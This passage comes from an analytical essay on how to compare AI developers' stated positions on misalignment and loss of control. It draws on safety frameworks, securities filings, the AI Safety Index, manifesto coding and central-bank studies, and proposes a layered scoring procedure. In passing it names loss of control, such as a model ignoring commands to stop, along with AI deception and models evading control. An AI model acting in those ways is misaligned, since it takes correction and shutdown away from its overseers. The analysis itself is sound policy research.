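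xAI (2026) replaced that version on 30 June 2026 and now defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This is broader than Meta's definition because the loss need not be permanent. If a model spent an hour ignoring every command to stop and then obeyed, that would be loss of control under xAI's definition but not Meta's.

In this version xAI says it tests models in simulated deployments and sandboxes (closed-off computer environments), monitors them after release, and will go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. It no longer mentions MASK or includes any number, and the section on loss of control drops the sentence about misaligned values. Outsiders could check the old commitment, though it was weak. The new one covers more, but they can't check it. xAI also says it estimates the probability and severity of each major risk, but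 it doesn't publish an estimate for loss of control.

xAI notes that it took its framework's four main risks from the European code of practice, whose safety chapter it signed. Musk's alarm therefore does not explain why loss of control is one of them.

### SpaceX's filing

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and made its registration statement public on 20 May (Axios, *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*, 2026). Swift's *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks* (2026) describes the filing's disclosures as among the most comprehensive inventories of regulatory risk published by a large AI developer.

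The warnings about Grok in the first half of the risk factors are mostly about law, content and reputation. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, describes an Irish privacy inquiry, investigations into explicit images, and the extra legal risk of an "Unhinged" voice mode. "Loss of control" there refers to rockets, which could break up or go off course while returning over populated land. Sycophancy and "AI deception" appear in a list of hazards that also includes defamation and copyright infringement. xAI's framework treats these two tendencies as possible signs that people could lose control of a model, but the filing lists them as possible grounds for lawsuits.

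Alphabet could say that frontier AI is the business of one unit among many. That excuse is weaker for SpaceX, because by its own figures it spent $12.7 billion of its $20.7 billion in 2025 capital spending on AI.

*SpaceX Just Told the SEC What Could Crash Its Stock Overnight* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the company's filing lists Musk's political statements and the media attention he attracts as risks to shareholders. The prospectus also contains a standard notice that SpaceX has authorised nobody to give investors information beyond the prospectus and any supplements it approves, so for the purposes of the share sale, SpaceX disclaimed in advance anything Musk might post.

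SpaceX did not make Musk's account an official channel after the sale either. In a notice to the regulator on 15 June, it said it would announce important news mainly through its investor relations page and its X account, @SpaceX. Roy and Singh (2026) reported the same arrangement in *SpaceX to release results on website, X only, bypassing wire services*. Tesla, by contrast, had named Musk's account as a channel.

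### When outsiders hold the filing to a post

Two disputes show that an executive's posts can still matter to a filing that disclaims them. The first was over Anthropic's contract to rent computing power from SpaceX. The prospectus described payments of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with either side able to end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reported that, around the end of May, Musk posted that it was "a short-term deal" and that SpaceX had asked for the short term in case it needed the computers back.

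Campbell, in *Elon Musk's Very Loud IPO Quiet Period*, thought details such as SpaceX's guarantee of 180 days of revenue should have been in the prospectus from the start. At the full monthly fee, 180 days are worth about $7.5 billion and three years about $45 billion. SpaceX later added the missing details, so part of the post became an official statement with full legal liability.

The second dispute was about xAI itself. In March 2026, after most of xAI's co-founders had left, Musk posted that the company was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". On 16 June SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX's IPO filing mentioned neither the departures nor the post. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that the group wanted to know whether SpaceX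 had considered testing xAI's assets for a loss of value. The takeover had valued xAI at $250 billion.

The letter is not about safety. SOC owned no SpaceX shares and had criticised the company before. SpaceX had at least told investors in general terms about personnel changes and restructuring at its AI business. Still, SOC treated a chief executive's post as evidence of something the company knew, and used it to judge the company's most formal document.

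That method works for facts about the business, which Musk is in a position to know, but less well for his forecasts. If an investor complained that SpaceX had left out his view that AI will end up in charge, the company could reply that this is one man's prediction about the distant future. The reply would be awkward because Musk is the company's chief executive, chairman and controlling shareholder, but it would probably be good enough.

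### What the leaders' words predict

| | Leaders' remarks | Company documents |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024–25 | LeCun: "complete B.S."; Zuckerberg: deception is a "longer-term" risk | A framework for catastrophic outcomes, with no section on loss of control |
| Meta, 2026 | Zuckerberg: the most common concerns are overblown | Loss of control defined, with four scenarios; Muse Spark 1.1 rated "moderate or lower" |
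| xAI, 2024–25 | Musk: 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad"; AI will be in charge | Dishonesty below one in two on MASK |
| xAI, 2026 | Musk backs a call to slow down | Loss of control defined; no numerical limit |

xAI's leaders seem far more worried about losing control of AI than Meta's do, but Meta has the more detailed policy in the companies' 2026 documents. A company can commit to little even when its leaders are alarmed, and it can adopt a formal policy even when they scorn the concern, so readers can't infer the contents of its documents from its leaders' remarks, or the reverse.

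The mismatch is most informative at xAI, because Musk could remove it. His shares let him choose SpaceX's board, so nobody there could easily stop him from turning his warnings into rules. He may think that rules would not help, or that they would put xAI at too great a disadvantage against competitors. Whatever the reason, xAI's framework is a better guide than his warnings to what the company has committed to do.

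Meta's case is less settled. Its framework commits it to safeguards against loss of control, a danger its chief executive has mostly played down. So far this commitment has required little of Meta, because Muse Spark 1.1 stayed below the level at which the safeguards become compulsory.

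## How does the choice of texts bias comparisons between developers?

Small differences in which texts a rater collects can change how developers compare. Meta would look more worried than xAI about losing control of AI if the rater compared their safety frameworks, but far less worried if the rater compared their leaders' remarks.

### The AI Safety Index

The best-known rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July with evidence up to 3 June. Institute staff collected the evidence and sorted it under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then read it and graded nine companies from A to F in six areas.

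Two of the indicators concern what companies write and say about extreme risks. For "Existential Safety Strategy", staff look for plans to keep AGI under control in official documents, research papers and blog posts. They mention safety frameworks only briefly, because another area covers them, and leave out texts that mainly advise governments or other outsiders. For "Extreme-Risk Transparency & Engagement", they collect blog posts, testimony, interviews and signed statements, and assess how often, how specifically and how prominently a company and its leaders discuss catastrophe. Their rules for this indicator exclude technical papers, model cards and safety frameworks.

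| Company | Texts listed as evidence of a strategy | Grade for existential safety | Texts listed as evidence of public warnings | Grade for information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two frameworks, *Core Views*, an essay by Amodei, a post by Bowman | D+ | Amodei's essays, interviews and testimony | B+ |
| OpenAI | Strategy page, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Preparedness Framework, survey answers | D+ | Altman's remarks since 2015, company posts | B- |
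| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, the 2025 technical paper, two posts by a research team | D | Interviews with Hassabis and Legg, remarks by Pichai | B- |
| Meta | Scaling framework, two posts by Zuckerberg | F | Remarks by Zuckerberg, Clegg and Alexandr Wang, the scaling framework | D+ |
| xAI | Two versions of its 2025 framework | F | Musk's remarks since 2014 | D |

Neither indicator has its own grade. The grade for existential safety also covers monitoring of AI inside the company, published safety research and support for outside researchers. The grade for information sharing covers ten indicators, including whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the institute's own statement against building superintelligence. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Outsiders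 therefore cannot work out how much Musk's warnings raised xAI's grades or how much Zuckerberg's scepticism lowered Meta's.

The staff did not always follow their own rules. They credited Meta with its 2026 framework and held the weakening of Anthropic's scaling policy against Anthropic, both under the indicator that excludes frameworks. They also removed Yann LeCun's "complete B.S." remark because he had left Meta, but kept Nick Clegg's comparison with a "moral panic", although Clegg had left too. They replaced LeCun's remark with a warning about engineered bioweapons that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, co-wrote before he joined the company.

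Each of these choices is defensible. But Meta's entry expressed more alarm in the latest edition partly because the staff changed whose statements they counted, and partly because Meta added loss of control to its framework in April. A reader who compared the last two editions could easily attribute the whole change to Meta.

One of the institute's main findings is that leaders' "reassuring public messaging" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverges from what the companies do. "Reassuring" is an odd word for xAI, because the staff's own evidence includes Musk telling jurors, in his lawsuit against Altman, that AI "could kill us all". The experts noticed a different gap at xAI, where the founder is alarmed but the company rarely mentions the subject.

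### Did Google DeepMind lose its strategy?

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed Google DeepMind's long technical paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, under the heading "Company Strategy". In the next edition, published that December, the institute reported "No explicit strategy found" for the same company. Someone who read only these two entries might think Google DeepMind had abandoned its plan.

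It had not, since the same paper is in the December evidence, under "Research agenda and efforts", with much the same summary. Anthropic and OpenAI received identically worded verdicts, although the July edition had listed four strategy texts for each of them. The staff had changed what they meant by "strategy". In July they listed almost any document relevant to the subject, including a safety framework of about 2,000 words that was all they had for xAI. By December they wanted a text that explains how the company will make sure it can control or align AGI.

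The paper was a borderline case from the start. Its authors call it "a roadmap rather than a solution", and the staff had already labelled it a "technical report/research agenda" in July. The new label also seems to have had little effect on the grades. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), no company scored above a D for existential safety "for the second consecutive edition", so the experts were already giving low grades when the staff still called the documents strategies.

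### Ratings of formal documents only

SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, avoids the problem of leaders' remarks by rating only companies' published safety frameworks. It looks at how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its own grades on safety frameworks, which were B- for Anthropic, C+ for OpenAI, C for Google DeepMind, C- for Meta and D for xAI.

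Grading developers only on their frameworks prevents Musk's warnings from raising xAI's grade or LeCun's jokes from lowering Meta's, which helps anyone who wants to compare commitments. But a rater who reads only frameworks will miss any decision that a company announces elsewhere. For example, Anthropic's delay in training its next model, which Amodei announced in an essay, would not count until the company wrote something similar into its policy.

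In September 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, compared the answers that AI developers had submitted to a voluntary questionnaire from the G7 governments. The developers all answered the same questions for the same audience, which makes their answers unusually easy to compare. But the comparison leaves out companies that did not take part, and companies with something awkward to report have the most reason to decline.

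### Seventy-five documents from three companies

Academic researchers have to choose texts too. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied how chatbot companies write about safety. They chose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by market share. They considered Microsoft but dropped it because most of its documents were for business customers. The study does not include Meta or xAI.

The researchers searched each company's website through Google for any of the words harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability or mitigation. They took the top 25 results, removed duplicates, marketing and anything written by outsiders, and finished collecting in July 2025. The 75 documents are 38 updates, 28 opinion or "perspective" pieces and 9 help or research pages. Two of the researchers developed the categories together on samples of the documents, and one then coded the whole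 set.

De and colleagues concluded that the companies spread responsibility for safety among themselves, users and governments, but leave it unclear who would answer for harm. The companies present their own committees and experts as the natural guardians of AI. They welcome regulation as long as it is light, or "surgical" in Anthropic's word. They also compare AI with nuclear power and aviation. De and colleagues warn other researchers against adopting this picture uncritically.

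The conclusions about tone are convincing because the researchers found the same patterns at all three companies. The study is much less useful for comparing companies on misalignment, which was not its purpose. None of the seven search words is "alignment", "misalignment" or "control", so a page about models that deceive their developers would appear only if it contained one of the seven. The finding that nobody accepts liability may also be partly due to the kind of text studied, because companies rarely discuss liability in blog posts and a search of this kind was unlikely to find documents that investors can sue over.

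The researchers restricted their search to company websites to avoid "individually authored or external commentary". This treats leaders unequally. An essay that Altman signs on OpenAI's site can qualify, but one that Amodei signs on his own site cannot, even if both announce company decisions.

Taking 25 results from each company prevents a company from dominating the sample by publishing more. But it creates a smaller problem, because 25 pages might be most of what one company has written about safety and a small fraction of what another has. In the second case, which pages the researchers see depends on the search engine.

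### How political scientists measured the problem

Political scientists faced this problem long before anyone compared AI developers. Since the late 1970s, researchers in what became the Comparative Manifesto Project have collected parties' election manifestos, split them into short statements and assigned each statement to a policy category. They place a party on a left-right scale by subtracting the percentage of left-wing statements from the percentage of right-wing ones. When a party had no manifesto, or the researchers could not find it, they coded a substitute, known as a proxy document, such as a leader's speech.

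In 2012 the political scientist Kostas Gemenis argued in *Electoral Studies* that using proxy documents had introduced errors into the project's data, and that these errors tended to place the affected parties too close to the political centre.

Suppose a party's manifesto has 200 statements, of which 80 are right-wing and 40 are left-wing. The party scores 40% minus 20%, or +20. Its leader then gives a speech of 200 statements, most of which thank supporters or attack a rival, so only 20 are right-wing and 10 are left-wing. Coded from the speech, the party scores 10% minus 5%, or +5. Its policies are the same, but its score is only a quarter as far from the centre because most of the speech was about other things.

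Kenneth Benoit and colleagues replied in the same journal that researchers can avoid this bias with a better scale. They favoured one built on the ratio of right-wing to left-wing statements, which is two to one in both the manifesto and the speech. That works if the leader shortened everything in proportion, but not if the leader left out the party's least popular policies, because then the ratio is wrong.

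The direction of the error also depends on the measure when researchers compare AI developers. On a left-right scale, zero is the middle, so irrelevant text makes a party look more centrist. On a scale of alarm about misalignment, zero is the lowest score, so irrelevant text makes a company look calmer. If a researcher measured the share of sentences about misalignment, Anthropic's prospectus would make the company look calm, because most of it is about ordinary business matters. If the researcher instead looked for the most alarming sentence, the prospectus's length would make Anthropic look more worried, because a longer document is more likely to contain a very alarming sentence.

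### Volume, genre and audience

Developers that publish more texts can look more worried about misalignment than equally worried developers that publish fewer. Suppose each text has an independent 10% chance of containing an alarming sentence about misalignment. The chance that at least one text contains such a sentence is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, for a company with 5 texts and 1 − 0.9^40, or 98.5%, for a company with 40. A reader who collects striking quotations will therefore probably find none at the first company and almost certainly find one at the second.

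The calculation assumes that the texts are independent of one another, which is not quite true. A company whose lawyers remove the word "extinction" from one page will probably remove it from the next. If all 40 texts were copies of one another, the probability would stay at 10%, so for a real company it is somewhere between 10% and the calculated figure. The same calculation applies to reassuring sentences. A company that publishes a great deal will have both alarming and reassuring sentences, so critics and admirers can each quote the company accurately.

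Developers differ widely in how much they publish. Based on approximate lengths given by the Future of Life Institute in July 2025, the strategy texts it had found totaled about 86,000 words for Google DeepMind, 26,000 for Anthropic, 16,000 for OpenAI, 11,000 for Meta and 2,000 for xAI. Google DeepMind had 43 times as many words as xAI but only three times as many documents, because one paper accounts for about 80,000 of its words. Whether Google DeepMind or Anthropic had published more on the subject depends on whether one counts words or documents.

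The number of texts a developer publishes can also be evidence of its effort on safety. The 2026 index lists 46 research publications on extreme risks since 2023 for Anthropic, 40 for Google DeepMind, 28 for OpenAI, 9 for Meta and none for xAI. According to the Future of Life Institute, the top three scored above the rest on existential safety only because they had a stronger record of research and support for outside researchers. Crediting this record is fair in a grade for effort, since safety research takes work, but the publication counts are not a ranking of how dangerous each company thinks AI is.

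Different kinds of documents vary in how alarming they normally sound. Comparing Anthropic's prospectus, which has to list dangers, with xAI's framework would exaggerate the difference between the two companies. Comparing the developers' frameworks with each other is better, but it can hide real differences because SB 53 requires every large developer to cover models that evade control.

People say different things to different audiences. When Musk told jurors that AI could kill everyone, he was trying to win a case against a competitor. The Future of Life Institute sees a difference between Google DeepMind's leader, Demis Hassabis, who told Time magazine that AI "could also be terribly destructive", and Google's leader, Sundar Pichai, who said at an international summit in Paris that "The biggest risk could be missing out." The two may well differ, but people also speak differently in a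 magazine interview than in a summit speech, and Pichai sounded more worried when a podcaster asked him directly about catastrophe.

One way to check for this bias is to compare statements that the same speaker made to the same kind of audience. In 2023 Altman urged US senators to introduce licences for powerful AI. In 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. He was testifying to legislators both times, so the audience can't explain much of the change, and more likely his position or his interests had changed. Both remarks are about regulation, so they are weak evidence of any change in his views on misalignment.

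### Date, fame and silence

Old texts distort a comparison when it includes them for some companies but not for others. The 2026 index still includes a 2014 remark by Musk and a 2015 remark by Altman, both of which predate their AI companies, but it no longer includes LeCun's remark from 2024. The index's staff carry quotations over from one edition to the next in a section called "Recap", so a strong remark can remain in the evidence for years without anyone repeating it.

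Missing a new text can distort a comparison more than keeping an old one. To assess xAI, the Future of Life Institute gave its experts the framework of 20 August 2025 and wrote that it had found no evidence of "subsequent or ongoing progress" on existential safety. But xAI had published its next framework, which includes a sentence about misaligned values, five months before the deadline for evidence. The newer text might not have changed xAI's F for existential safety, but it contradicts the claim that nothing had happened since August.

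A comparison can also become outdated after its deadline for evidence. The index includes evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so it omits the employees' letter, Amodei's essays on slowing down and OpenAI's proposal for limits on superintelligence. Anyone citing it in December as the companies' current position would miss most of the year's important texts.

Fame biases a comparison because journalists interview famous people and repeat their most striking remarks. Musk's estimates of the chance of disaster are much easier to find than xAI's framework, though the framework contains the company's commitments. For Google DeepMind, the index quotes Hassabis at length but has nothing from Koray Kavukcuoglu. That was reasonable in June, but Kavukcuoglu has since succeeded Hassabis as head, so a writer who relied on the same quotations now would miss the current head's views.

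Readers may also mistake silence for denial or indifference. The leaders of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, hardly ever discuss extreme risks. Their silence is almost no evidence of what they think, because Beijing had told the company not to speak to the media without approval, according to a Reuters report cited by the Future of Life Institute.

Z.ai, another Chinese company, has published no strategy for existential risk, so it would look much like DeepSeek in a comparison based only on public documents. But when it answered the institute's survey in 2026, Z.ai said that it has an internal strategy. Outsiders cannot judge whether that strategy is any good, and the experts gave both companies an F. It is still accurate to say that neither company has published a strategy, but it would be wrong to say that Z.ai has none.

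The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its staff often cannot tell whether a company does little or only discloses little, because companies control what they disclose. The experts disagreed about how to treat missing information when they graded protection for whistleblowers. Some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and the French developer Mistral, while others noted in the companies' favour that nobody had reported any retaliation. A lack of reports is weak evidence either way, because employees who fear retaliation do not usually talk to the press.

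### Scoring the same companies three times

The illustrative scores below show how the results change when the companies stay the same and only the texts change. They rate how strongly each developer's texts say that misalignment could cause human extinction or permanent loss of control, and they are based on only a handful of passages per company.

A company scores 0 if it says nothing about the danger or denies it. It scores 1 if it treats misalignment or loss of control as a risk without saying the result could be extinction or could be permanent. It scores 2 if it mentions one of those outcomes but leaves the reader to infer a step, for instance by reporting other people's concern or combining several causes. It scores 3 if it says outright that AI could kill everyone or take control permanently. Formal documents are texts the company published, except those signed by its chief executive.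 Leaders' statements include anything by a founder, chief executive or chief scientist, whatever the date. Only the strongest passage of each kind counts.

| Developer | Strongest passage in a formal document | Score | Strongest statement by a leader | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Prospectus: concerns that AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | 2 | Amodei, 2026: scenarios in which AI systems exterminate humanity | 3 |
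| Google DeepMind | 2025 paper: harms that "permanently destroy humanity" as an example of severe harm | 2 | Legg, 2011: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" chance of extinction if AI is badly done | 3 |
| OpenAI | Superalignment post, 2023: disempowerment "or even human extinction" | 3 | Altman, 2015: "greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | 3 |
| Meta | 2026 framework: control that people "cannot feasibly regain" | 2 | Zuckerberg: "making sure humanity maintains control over superintelligence" | 1 |
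| xAI | December 2025 framework: values "misaligned with humanity's interests" | 1 | Musk, 2025: "AI's gonna be in charge" | 3 |

These scores produce three rankings. The third uses the strongest text of any kind, so each company keeps the higher of its two scores.

| Place | Formal documents | Leaders' statements | Strongest text of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | OpenAI (3) | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI (3) | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI (3) |
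| Next | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta (2) | | |
| Last | xAI (1) | Meta (1) | Meta (2) |

xAI moves from last place to joint first, and Meta moves from the middle to last. Anthropic, which many people think of as the most worried developer, is behind OpenAI in the ranking by formal documents. The reason is one post from 2023 whose authors have both left OpenAI. In the third ranking, four of the five companies have the maximum score. Looking for the strongest text anywhere removes nearly all the differences between developers, because almost every company has had at least one leader who said something frightening.

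Other coders would score some of these passages differently. A strict coder might give Musk a 2 because he did not mention misalignment when he predicted that AI would be in charge. A generous coder might give Anthropic a 3 for the passages in Claude's constitution on AI takeover and flawed values. Either change would alter at least one of the rankings.

Counting only texts since the start of 2025 has an even larger effect. OpenAI loses the superalignment post and falls to 2 for formal documents, because its strategy page mentions "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" without tying it specifically to misalignment. Altman's 2015 post also drops out, and his November 2026 statement with Greg Brockman scores only 2 because they warned that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control. Google DeepMind loses Legg's estimate and falls to 1 for leaders' statements, based on the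 DeepMind Institute's reference to "potential for loss of control". Only Anthropic and xAI then score 3 for leaders' statements, and xAI is still last for formal documents.

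## How should texts that disagree be weighed?

xAI is last among the five developers if a rater counts only formal documents, and joint first if the rater counts only leaders' statements. Anyone comparing developers therefore needs a rule for texts that conflict, and should settle on it before finding out which company it favours.

### Six rules

The most cautious rule is to count only formal documents. Someone in the company usually had to approve them, and every large developer has to publish at least one, so a rater can compare developers using the same kind of document. But a reader who followed this rule would have missed that alignment was one reason for Anthropic's training delay, because only Dario Amodei's essay mentioned that reason.

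One approach is to give the most weight to the highest-ranking speaker, because a chief executive can often overrule the people who wrote the company's policy. This rule works badly for xAI. Elon Musk expects AI to end up in charge, so his words would rank xAI among the most worried developers, but xAI has turned few of his worries into commitments.

A lawyer might prefer the text that carries the most legal liability, since people choose their words carefully when a false statement could cost billions of dollars. For a listed company, this is usually a securities filing. Anthropic's filing is informative about misbehaviour by its own models. In SpaceX's filing, "loss of control" refers to rockets, so it is nearly useless for this purpose.

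Companies change their minds, which is a good reason to follow the most recent text. A blog post from 2015 shouldn't outweigh a policy from 2026. But at Google DeepMind, following the later text would mean discarding October measurements of its AI progress in favor of a remark in a November interview.

A company's conduct needs interpreting just as its words do, though some readers will trust conduct more because a delay costs money and an essay costs almost nothing. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed safeguards, it may have thought the risk was low, misjudged what its framework required, or been in a hurry, and the release alone doesn't show which. Conduct also can't show what a company thinks about systems that nobody has built yet.

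The remaining rule is to write a layered report, which lists assertions, commitments and beliefs separately and never merges them into one score. Musk's forecast then goes under belief and xAI's framework mostly under commitment, so there is no need to choose between them. This seems the best of the six rules, but some sentences don't fit in one layer. OpenAI's 2023 promise to "operate as if these risks are existential", for example, commits the company to acting on a claim that it declined to make. Texts can also conflict within a layer, as Google DeepMind's October report and November interview may do. Governments and central banks have had the same problem for much longer.

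### When a president's words bind a state

In May 1973 Australia sued France to stop its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and did not take part in the case. The International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974) lists six occasions between June and October 1974 on which French officials signalled an end to these tests. They included a diplomatic note, a television interview, a speech at the United Nations and a press conference by the president. France hedged in the note, saying that the coming tests would be the last "in the normal course of events". When someone pointed out to the defence minister in October that he had left out those words, he agreed.

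The Court held that France's statements, taken as a whole, bound France, though Australia's attorney-general had thought they did not protect his country. It gave the most weight to the president's statements. The promise was binding because France intended to be bound, which the Court inferred from the words and the circumstances. France did not need to put the promise in writing, address it to Australia or get anyone's acceptance. Since Australia had wanted the tests to end, the Court found nothing left to decide.

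The International Law Commission (2006), a United Nations body of legal experts, built on this case and later ones in ten Guiding Principles. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind a state by declaration because of their offices. Other officials can do so only in areas where the state has authorised them. To create obligations, a declaration must be public, show a will to be bound and be stated "in clear and specific terms". If its scope is in doubt, the narrower reading applies. The state can't revoke the declaration arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on what the declaration said about revocation, how far others relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

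A speaker's high office is not enough to make a remark a binding commitment. In 1975, during a border dispute with Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso, Mali's president told a news agency that his government would comply even if a mediation commission put the frontier through Bamako, Mali's capital. Burkina Faso later argued that this bound Mali to accept the commission's solution. Mali called the remark "a witticism of the kind regularly uttered at press conferences". The International Court of Justice (1986) held that it had no legal effect, because the two countries could easily have signed an agreement to accept the result and had not done so.

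The same reasoning helps sort the promises in Amodei's essays. The delay of the next model to January is clear and specific. His remark that "we would stop" if safe AI looked impossible is neither clear nor specific, and Anthropic's board could have made it binding by writing it into the scaling policy. A reader should treat it much as the Court treated the remark about Bamako.

The case also supports keeping the layers separate, because a commitment to stop something need not include an assertion that it was wrong. France maintained that its tests had broken no rule of international law, and the Court still held it to its promise to stop.

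The analogy has limits. A foreign minister can bind a state, but companies have no settled rule on whether a chief scientist can speak for them. The Court also relied on good faith between states, whereas an executive's essay may be marketing even if every sentence in it is true. And a developer can usually replace a voluntary policy without having to justify the change to anyone, as Anthropic did when it dropped its general commitment to pause. The principles are therefore much more useful for deciding which words amount to a commitment than for predicting whether the company will keep it.

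### Do speeches predict what a central bank will do?

The US Federal Reserve sets interest rates through a committee, which normally issues a joint statement after each of its eight scheduled meetings a year. Committee members also give speeches between meetings. The joint statement resembles an AI developer's formal document, and the Chair's speeches resemble a chief executive's essays. Economists can check the statements and speeches against a long series of interest rate decisions, but people who study AI developers have no comparable record.

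Ferreira, Garzeri and colleagues (2024), in *The not so quiet revolution*, measured how much each kind of text improves forecasts of the interest rate. They started with a model based on economic data and added the topics discussed in the committee's statements, then its minutes, then speeches, first by the Chair and then by less and less central officials. They tested the forecasts on data from January 2013 to February 2020. In the table, a score of 13 means that the model assigned roughly 14% more probability to what happened than the model without texts did.

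| Texts in the model | Gain, three months ahead | Gain, six months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 9.32 | 6.89 |
| + minutes | 12.99 | 10.26 |
| + Chair's speeches | 12.73 | 9.66 |
| + Vice Chair's speeches | 12.59 | 7.07 |
| + other governors' speeches | 10.61 | 5.10 |
| + voting regional presidents' speeches | 8.89 | -2.20 |
| + non-voting regional presidents' speeches | -3.15 | -3.55 |

These figures favour formal documents, but less strongly than they appear to. The Chair's speeches alone improved the three-month forecast by 6.70, so they contain information, but most of it was already in the statements and minutes. Ferreira and colleagues ran two significance tests, and by one of them chance could explain eleven of the fourteen figures. Each added text also gives a model more to estimate, which can make its forecasts worse even if the speeches are informative.

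An earlier study, Hayo and Neuenkirch's *Do Federal Reserve Communications Help Predict Federal Funds Target Rate Decisions?* (2009), reached almost the opposite conclusion about speeches. It examined 75 decisions between 1998 and 2006. A model using the previous decision, the last statement and communications between meetings, most of them speeches, predicted 65 correctly, compared with 59 for a model using the previous decision and economic data. Speeches by regional presidents were as informative as those by governors, while formal reports and hearings added nothing, perhaps because there were so few of them.

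Part of the contrast may come from how the researchers read the speeches. Hayo and Neuenkirch recorded whether each speech pointed to higher, lower or unchanged rates. Ferreira and colleagues measured how much of each speech was about subjects such as inflation or jobs. Under the second method, a speech in which a banker announces that inflation is beaten could look much the same as one in which a banker warns that it is back. Counting how often a company mentions misalignment, without recording what the company says about it, has the same problem.

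Swanson and Jayawickrema (2025), in *Speeches by the Fed Chair Are More Important Than FOMC Announcements*, added up the price movements around 411 speeches by the Federal Reserve Chair and 360 committee announcements from 1988 to 2023. For shares and 30-year government bonds, the total was 30–40% larger for the speeches, partly because there were more of them. The Vice Chair's speeches mattered much less. These totals measure what traders treated as news, not whether they were right. Swanson and Jayawickrema explain that the Chair often prepares markets for a decision, so the announcement is rarely a surprise. Amodei's essays have sometimes prepared readers for decisions in the same way, as when he promised outside evaluators in September.

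Disagreement can be informative too. *Is a word to the wise indeed enough?*, a study of the European Central Bank, found that disagreement among officials helped to predict decisions when it concerned economic growth, but that simple formulas based on economic data predicted better than the officials' comments did. The Chicago Fed's *Communicating Monetary Policy by Committee*, based on 481 speeches, found that speeches in line with the Chair's message strengthen its effect and conflicting ones weaken it.

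A central bank sets its interest rate eight times a year, so researchers can learn whose speeches predict its decisions. A frontier developer seldom decides whether to delay a model, and each decision is different, so nobody can calculate how well Shane Legg's remarks, for example, predict what Google DeepMind will do. The studies give some reason to start with the joint text and then read the leader's statements for new information, but they don't justify precise weights, such as counting an essay half as much as a safety framework.

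### A procedure for comparing developers

1. **Fix the claim.** "Takes misalignment seriously" is too vague to compare. "Misaligned AI could cause human extinction or permanent loss of control" is specific enough to look for in a text.
2. **Choose the sense of "position".** Decide whether the comparison is about assertions, commitments or beliefs. If it is about all three, keep a separate list for each.
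3. **Collect the same types of text from the same period for every company.** If a company has no text of some type, leave the space empty. Using an interview in place of a missing framework would bring back the bias of proxy documents.
4. **Record the speaker, role, channel and approval for each text.** Use the role the person held on the day, and write "not stated" if nobody has published who approved the text.
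5. **Code silence separately from denial.** A company that has published nothing about extinction gets a different code from one that has called the idea nonsense.
6. **Report disagreement inside a company as a finding.** If two assertions or two beliefs conflict, print both with their dates. A later commitment replaces an earlier one only if it is clear and comes from someone able to bind the company.
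7. **Test the ranking under another rule.** If a company's place changes when leaders' statements replace formal documents, say so beside the ranking.

### A complete entry: Anthropic

This entry uses the claim in the first step and covers January 2025 to November 2026.

| Item | Content | Speaker, channel and date | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Training is imperfect and could give Claude flawed values; AI takeover is among the worst outcomes | Company, constitution, January 2026 | Not stated |
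| Assertion | Severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment in current models is "very unlikely" | Company, risk report, 14 August 2026 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Assertion | There are concerns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Company, S-1 as filed on 26 October 2026 | Top officers and most directors sign it |
| Commitment | Regular risk reports; freedom to pause, but no general duty | Company, scaling policy 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Board |
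| Commitment | Outside evaluators inside the company; next model delayed to January | Amodei as chief executive, personal site, September and November 2026 | Not stated; the company has acted on both |
| Belief | 10–25% chance that AI destroys humanity, with misalignment and misuse not separated | Amodei, as Nolan reported in October 2026 | None; personal estimate |
| Belief | Danger above 10% within the decade | Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science, public reply, 9 September 2026 | None; he called the estimate his own |
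| Silence | No company probability for future systems; most directors' views unknown | | |
| Denial | None in these texts | | |
| Disagreement | Amodei: the right choices can make the risks "very small". Hubinger: no plan yet "to solve alignment for superintelligence" | Essay, November 2026; reply, September 2026 | |
| Another rule | Joint first by formal documents, with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta; joint first by leaders' statements, with xAI | | |

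The two statements listed under disagreement are compatible, because Amodei wrote about what good choices could achieve and Hubinger wrote about what Anthropic had worked out so far. Both still belong in the entry, since a reader who saw only one would be misled about how confident the company's senior people are. The entry leaves out "we would stop" because it is too vague.

Anthropic is among the developers with the strongest warnings under both rules, but xAI is among them under only one. A rater could therefore include Anthropic without naming the rule used, but would need to name it before saying which other developers belong in the group.

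### Two objections

Critics could object that layered reports are too complicated for the public. A legislator with only ten minutes wants to know which company is most worried, and journalists will reduce an eleven-row table to one line anyway, perhaps inaccurately.

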